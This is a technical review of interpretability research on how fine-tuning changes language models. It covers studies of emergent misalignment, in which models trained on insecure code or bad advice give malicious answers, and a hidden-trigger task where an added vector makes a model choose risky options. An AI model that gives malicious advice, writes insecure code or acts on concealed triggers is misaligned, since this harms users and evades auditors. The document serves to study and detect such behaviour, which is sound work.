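A sparse change can still be readable. Suppose training pushes a neuron's value vector towards the vector for "Wait" but changes only 14 per cent of its 4,096 entries. If those entries are chosen at random, the change has a cosine similarity of about √0.14, or 0.37, with the "Wait" vector. If they are the entries with the largest magnitudes in the "Wait" vector, and that vector's entries are normally distributed, the similarity is about 0.73. Unrelated tokens would mostly score within a few hundredths of zero, so "Wait" should still be the closest token.

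Rank is a bigger obstacle because the important part of an almost full-rank change may be spread over thousands of vectors, as in the toxicity experiments.

The training signal may also be weaker. Supervised fine-tuning works by closing the gap between the model's predictions and the token frequencies in the data. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text itself, so on average there is no such gap. What remains is the relationship between tokens and reward. If token t has probability p_t, unembedding vector u_t and average reward r_t, and r̄ is the average reward over all tokens, the basic update pushes the final stream along

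Σ p_t (r_t − r̄) u_t.

Suppose a model continues with "Wait" 20 per cent of the time and "So" 80 per cent of the time, and reaches the right answer 60 per cent of the time after "Wait" and 50 per cent of the time after "So". The average reward is 0.52, so the coefficients are +0.016 for "Wait" and −0.016 for "So". If the model instead trained on example solutions that used "Wait" 60 per cent of the time, the coefficients would be +0.4 and −0.4. The two updates point in the same direction and would give the same word list, but the reinforcement learning update is 25 times smaller, so chance differences in which answers succeed could easily hide it.

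This is an inference from the gradient formula, and practical algorithms rescale rewards and updates, which changes the sizes. Running Diff Mining on OLMo-3's DPO and final checkpoints could test it, with written solutions as the reference text instead of web pages. A second copy of the DPO model, trained the same way as the final model but with random rewards, would show which tokens rise for reasons unrelated to better reasoning.

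## Do the readable changes cause the behaviour?

Researchers can test whether a direction is sufficient to cause the behaviour by adding it to the base model. If the base model then behaves like the fine-tuned one, its later layers can turn that direction into the behaviour, but fine-tuning may still have produced the behaviour in another way.

Researchers can also test whether the direction is necessary by removing it from the fine-tuned model. If the behaviour disappears, and removing a random direction leaves it intact, the behaviour depended on the direction. If the behaviour remains, a backup pathway may be responsible.

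Both tests change activations, so neither shows which weight changes matter. To find out, researchers reset some of the fine-tuned weights to their base values, or keep only those weights and reset the rest. The two edits can give opposite impressions of the same changes. Suppose a classifier is right whenever the correct label's score exceeds 2, and fine-tuning raises that score from 0 to 6, with the attention and feed-forward layers each adding 3 points. Resetting the attention weights leaves a score of 3, so accuracy stays the same and the attention changes look useless. Keeping only the attention changes also gives 3, so they look like all the model needs.

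### One direction for several kinds of bad advice

Emergent misalignment is a useful test case because narrow training has a broad effect. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers with security flaws, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

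*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) summarises two follow-up studies from the same year. Edward Turner and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment in small models, with adapters as small as a rank-1 LoRA on one weight matrix. Models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time while staying 99 per cent coherent. Anna Soligo and colleagues took the difference between such a model's average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction to the original model made it misaligned, and ablating it from many different misaligned models made them better aligned. The directions from models with different training data mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8.

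To describe what had changed in GPT-4o, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on pretraining text. They compared the features' activations before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. They then tried steering with the 1,000 features whose activations rose most on a set of test questions, and kept the ten that affected misalignment most. Adding these features made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting them made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

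They described each feature from the texts where it was most active, and also projected it onto the vocabulary:

| Feature | Typical texts | Some of its top tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | Toxic speech by morally questionable characters | killing, attackers, executions, allot, /car |
| Sarcastic advice | Satire that recommends reckless schemes | align, preferably, mission, compose |
| Scathing review | Hostile reviews of films, restaurants and the like | miserable, pathetic, dreadful, lousy |

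The toxic persona feature had the strongest effect, and its tokens give some idea of its content. The "sarcastic advice" feature also controls misalignment, but its tokens, in the second row, don't indicate sarcasm or advice. The vectors for formatting instructions also had a clear effect but uninformative tokens.

Subtracting a feature is also a weaker test of necessity than ablating it. Subtraction can push the model beyond neutral towards the opposite of toxic speech, which might suppress malicious answers whatever caused them. Because the researchers selected features for their steering effects, the experiment doesn't show how often a feature that rises during fine-tuning helps cause the behaviour.

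### Directions that don't transfer

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the shared direction depends heavily on the format of the training data. The researchers fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter models, Olmo-3.1 and Qwen2.5, on several datasets and compared the resulting misalignment directions. One dataset taught unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on such preferences can also cause emergent misalignment. The researchers rewrote some of the data as code with the same content.

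| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

In the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, 4.48 per cent of answers were misaligned. Ablating the "misalignment direction" extracted from that model lowered the rate to 1.30 per cent, but ablating the direction extracted from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28 per cent. An auditor could therefore make a model more misaligned by removing from it a direction extracted from another model.

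Li and colleagues also found that the closer a prompt's activation in the base model was to the average activation of the training prompts, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They calculated it after averaging prompts in groups of up to 20 and choosing the best layer, both of which make the relationship look stronger. Still, the base models showed almost no correlation under the same procedure.

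This evidence counts against a single direction for all emergent misalignment, but it does little to weaken Soligo and colleagues' result for models trained on conversational advice.

### Removing a direction before or after training

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested directions chosen before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same answers twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. For each of four topics, the main directions of the difference in activations formed a four-dimensional subspace. These subspaces overlapped far more than random ones would.

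Adding the subspace to the original model's activations increased the share of misaligned answers, which rose steadily with the strength of the addition, up to 45.4 per cent. A random vector of the same length had no effect. The directions are therefore sufficient to cause misaligned answers, and the original model could already respond to them without fine-tuning.

Removing the subspace throughout fine-tuning prevented more misalignment than removing it afterwards. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning gave 27.7 per cent misaligned answers. Removing the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced this to zero, while removing a random subspace left it at 27.5 per cent. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by 36 per cent, with an uncertainty range of 17 to 52 per cent. Other pathways may have caused the remaining misalignment, or the removal may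 have been too weak.

Removing the subspace may have achieved complete prevention simply by keeping the model from learning what its training data taught. The model also stopped giving the bad advice in that data, and its score on that task fell from 0.902 to 0. Nadaf measured both outcomes on the same alignment scale, so they don't provide independent evidence about what the intervention blocked.

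The most discouraging result for reading weight differences comes from three published misaligned models. The persona component made up only 0.3 per cent of their weight change, and subtracting it did not reduce misalignment. Nadaf notes that the directions used for the weight edits overlapped with the misalignment direction only about as much as chance would predict, so better-chosen directions might work.

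Fine-tuning can change how strongly existing neurons fire without changing the vectors they write, as it did with GPT-2's toxic value vectors, so a small component like this is not necessarily surprising. A readable activation difference can therefore cause a behaviour even if a projection of the weight difference would not reveal it.

### Restoring five attention heads

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) tried to locate the components that carry the change. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on three kinds of bad advice. For each resulting model, they copied the output of one attention head at a time into the base model and measured how far this moved the activations towards the misalignment direction. Of the 368 heads they ranked this way, three were in the top five for all three models.

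They then replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned model's top five heads with the base model's outputs on the same text while the fine-tuned model answered questions. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Top five heads restored | Random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
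| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers stayed as coherent as before. Each figure in the first two columns comes from only 144 answers to nine questions, but the difference between chosen and random heads is large for two of the three models.

The experiment doesn't isolate the weight changes in those heads. A head's output depends on the activations it receives, so restoring it also cancels some of what fine-tuning changed in earlier layers. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge this and don't claim to have found a complete circuit. They found the heads by their effect on an activation direction, so the result doesn't show whether the weight changes project to recognisable words.

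### Adapters that add almost the same vector everywhere

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a set-up where a weight change does nearly the same thing to every text, which makes the change easier to summarise. Out-of-context reasoning means combining facts scattered across the training data and using the conclusion elsewhere. For example, a model trained on distances from "City 12345" to other cities might later name the real city. In another task, a model that has learned to pick the safer of two options describes itself as cautious.

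Researchers trained rank-64 LoRA adapters on one feed-forward layer of Gemma 3 12B and recorded the vectors that each adapter added to the layer's output. They compared 40 of these vectors, half from the end of a training example and half from the end of a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly every pair had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1.

This shows that the direction of the added vectors hardly varies, but it is weaker evidence about their strength. If the adapter adds cᵢv at position i, any two of the added vectors have a cosine similarity of 1 or −1, however much cᵢ varies. To test a constant vector, the researchers averaged the adapter's output and added the result at a fixed strength. On a task where the model had to identify a mathematical function, this reproduced part of the adapter's effect, but less reliably. Vectors trained directly for the tasks did as well as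 LoRA or better, except on a task with a hidden trigger, where both methods did badly.

The simplicity may be largely due to the set-up. The researchers analysed adapters on the single layer that worked best for each task. When they trained adapters on all layers, the models hardly generalised on the city and function tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning of a whole model may not reduce to one vector.

The vectors were readable for only one of the tasks. The vector for safe choices projected to "cautious", "cautions", "lowering", words for reduction in several languages and, in tenth place, the unrelated word "clarinet". The vectors for cities and functions projected to words with no recognisable theme, although they also produced the behaviour.

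Vectors trained for the same function with different random seeds had low cosine similarities, so several quite different directions can each produce the same behaviour. The low similarity that Li and colleagues found between two misalignment directions therefore doesn't prove that the models differ in any important way. Their ablation result, in which removing the wrong direction made misalignment worse, is better evidence of a difference.

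A constant vector can produce conditional behaviour. In the task with a hidden trigger, the model had to choose the risky option only if the trigger was present. Adding the same vector to the last token every time gave nearly perfect accuracy on new examples of this choice, though the model couldn't report that it had a trigger. Wang, Engels and colleagues suggest that the vector changes the last token's attention queries so that heads attend to the trigger when it is present. Restoring the base model's queries removed the effect, which supports this explanation. Because the vector works through its effect on later attention heads, projecting it through the unembedding matrix could miss its function entirely.

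Reinforcement learning can also produce much of the gain from reasoning training when it trains only steering vectors and leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that such vectors nearly matched full fine-tuning on mathematics for most models and datasets, and that LoRA usually closed the remaining gap. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) found that a last-layer vector mainly affected the first word of the answer, where it promoted tokens such as "To" and "Step". This is a readable change that affects reasoning, but the vectors only show what a very restricted form of training can achieve, and unrestricted reinforcement learning may work differently.

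### Reverting and keeping weight changes in CLIP

The most complete comparison of readable weight changes with their effects uses CLIP, a vision-language model that places images and text in a shared space. In *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, Liao, Bao and Cao (2026) fine-tuned the last six layers of CLIP's image encoder on five classification tasks. CLIP doesn't generate text, so the results may not apply to language models.

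In one task, fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy at recognising 13 patterns in synthetic financial charts from 0.136 to 0.985. To read the changes, the researchers calculated how fine-tuning had altered each attention head's combined value and output matrices, and found the two main output directions of that change. They mapped these directions into the shared space and approximated each with ten phrases from a dictionary of more than 1,000. A head counted as readable if the ten included a phrase about the task and its best match with such a phrase was closer than that of 99.9 per cent of random directions.

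After training on the charts with financial labels, 41 of the 96 heads were readable. When the researchers replaced those labels with generic text and trained on the same images, the training still worked, but no heads were readable by this criterion, which covers only financial phrases. The new directions might have been readable as something else. Even so, the readable content came more from the text that training steered the images towards than from the images themselves. This fits the idea that the classification head in the film-review experiment kept sentiment words out of the writing weights.

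Liao and colleagues then tested the value and output changes together. The table shows how much reverting these changes hurt performance, and what share of the improvement remained when the model kept only these changes. The last two columns measure improvement by the model's loss and compare the value and output weights with random sets of the same number of changed weights from the same layers. Flowers appears twice because they tested two model sizes.

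| Task | Accuracy lost by reverting | Accuracy gain kept | Loss improvement kept | Same, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 0.0 points | 81% | 75% | 56% |
| Flowers, large model | 1.5 points | 55% | 63% | 34% |
| Satellite images | 1.0 points | 87% | 82% | 61% |
| Aircraft | 6.1 points | 43% | 50% | 28% |
| Flowers, smaller model | 3.0 points | 44% | 48% | 26% |

On the charts, reverting the value and output changes had no effect on accuracy, even though these changes alone produced most of the gain. The feed-forward changes alone produced 99 per cent of it, so either group can produce most of the gain without the other. Reverting the value and output changes did reduce the average margin between the correct label's score and that of its closest competitor, from 7.6 to 6.1. As with the two-part classifier above, the remaining margin was large enough that accuracy didn't fall.

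Even a random selection of the weight changes preserved more than half of the loss improvement on charts. The changes to the value and output weights did better than the random selection in all five cases, but the researchers matched the number of weights and not the total size of the changes, so some of the advantage may come from larger changes.

To test the readable directions, the researchers took models that kept the value and output changes, then removed the directions that matched task phrases. For charts, this eliminated 37 percentage points more of the original accuracy gain than removing random directions from the same heads. The difference was 74 points for satellite images and 8 to 18 for the other tasks. Satellite images were the only task where removing the readable directions eliminated at least half of what the value and output changes had achieved.

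This removal deletes everything a head writes along the chosen direction, including what it wrote before fine-tuning. In an earlier test on the chart model, the total along the selected directions was on average 28 times as large as the change from fine-tuning. The labels therefore identify directions that matter for the task, but the experiment can't show how much of their effect comes from the weight difference.

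### Training a model on what it would say

The experiments so far start with a trained model and look for a readable cause. Gurnee and colleagues also worked in the other direction, using a method they call counterfactual reflection training. The method is based on their view that a model's silent reasoning uses representations of things it might say later. If so, training what the model would say in a situation should change how it behaves there, even if it never says it.

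*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes training a model to state ethical principles when it was interrupted and asked to reflect. The model's behaviour also improved measurably in the same situations without an interruption, although it had not been trained on how to behave there. In these uninterrupted situations, the Jacobian lens now gave words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity". The paper reports that ablating these representations "largely reverts the behavioral improvement".

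This experiment comes closer than the others to confirming the causal claim for language models. The training acts on words, the same words appear in the readout, and removing their representations undoes most of the effect. But the experiment was designed to produce a change that can be put into words, so it can't show that ordinary fine-tuning works through such changes. The ablation also acts on activations, so it doesn't identify which weights produce the representations.

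The result would also be weaker evidence if removing the "ethical" and "honest" directions made the original model behave worse by a similar amount. Those directions might then support good behaviour in general, and the training might not have added them.

### What a causal direction leaves out

Finding a direction that controls a behaviour is much easier than accounting for everything training changed. When Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues steered GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature, it recommended more crimes but did not give more false answers. Steering with other features, such as one for sarcasm, did increase false answers. Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of harmful behaviours, and no single feature reproduced any of these mixtures.

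They also found that further fine-tuning can remove most of the broad misalignment while leaving some of the tendency to write insecure code. In a model misaligned by training on insecure code, 35 steps of fine-tuning on correct health advice reduced the misalignment score to 0.5 per cent. After longer training, the model was still more likely to write insecure code than one retrained on secure code. An auditor who looked only for the toxic persona might wrongly conclude that the original fine-tuning had been undone.

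A feature can also change before the behaviour it predicts becomes visible. When 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. The feature is therefore useful as a warning, but finding it in a readout doesn't establish that the model will behave badly.

To test whether the readable changes fully explain a fine-tuned language model's behaviour, researchers would need to split the weight difference into a part that projects to words and a remainder. They would then build one model with only the readable part and another with only the remainder, and compare both with the fully tuned model on the trained task and on unrelated prompts. Testing only the readable part could miss a remainder that works just as well, because either part alone might produce most of the improvement, as in CLIP.
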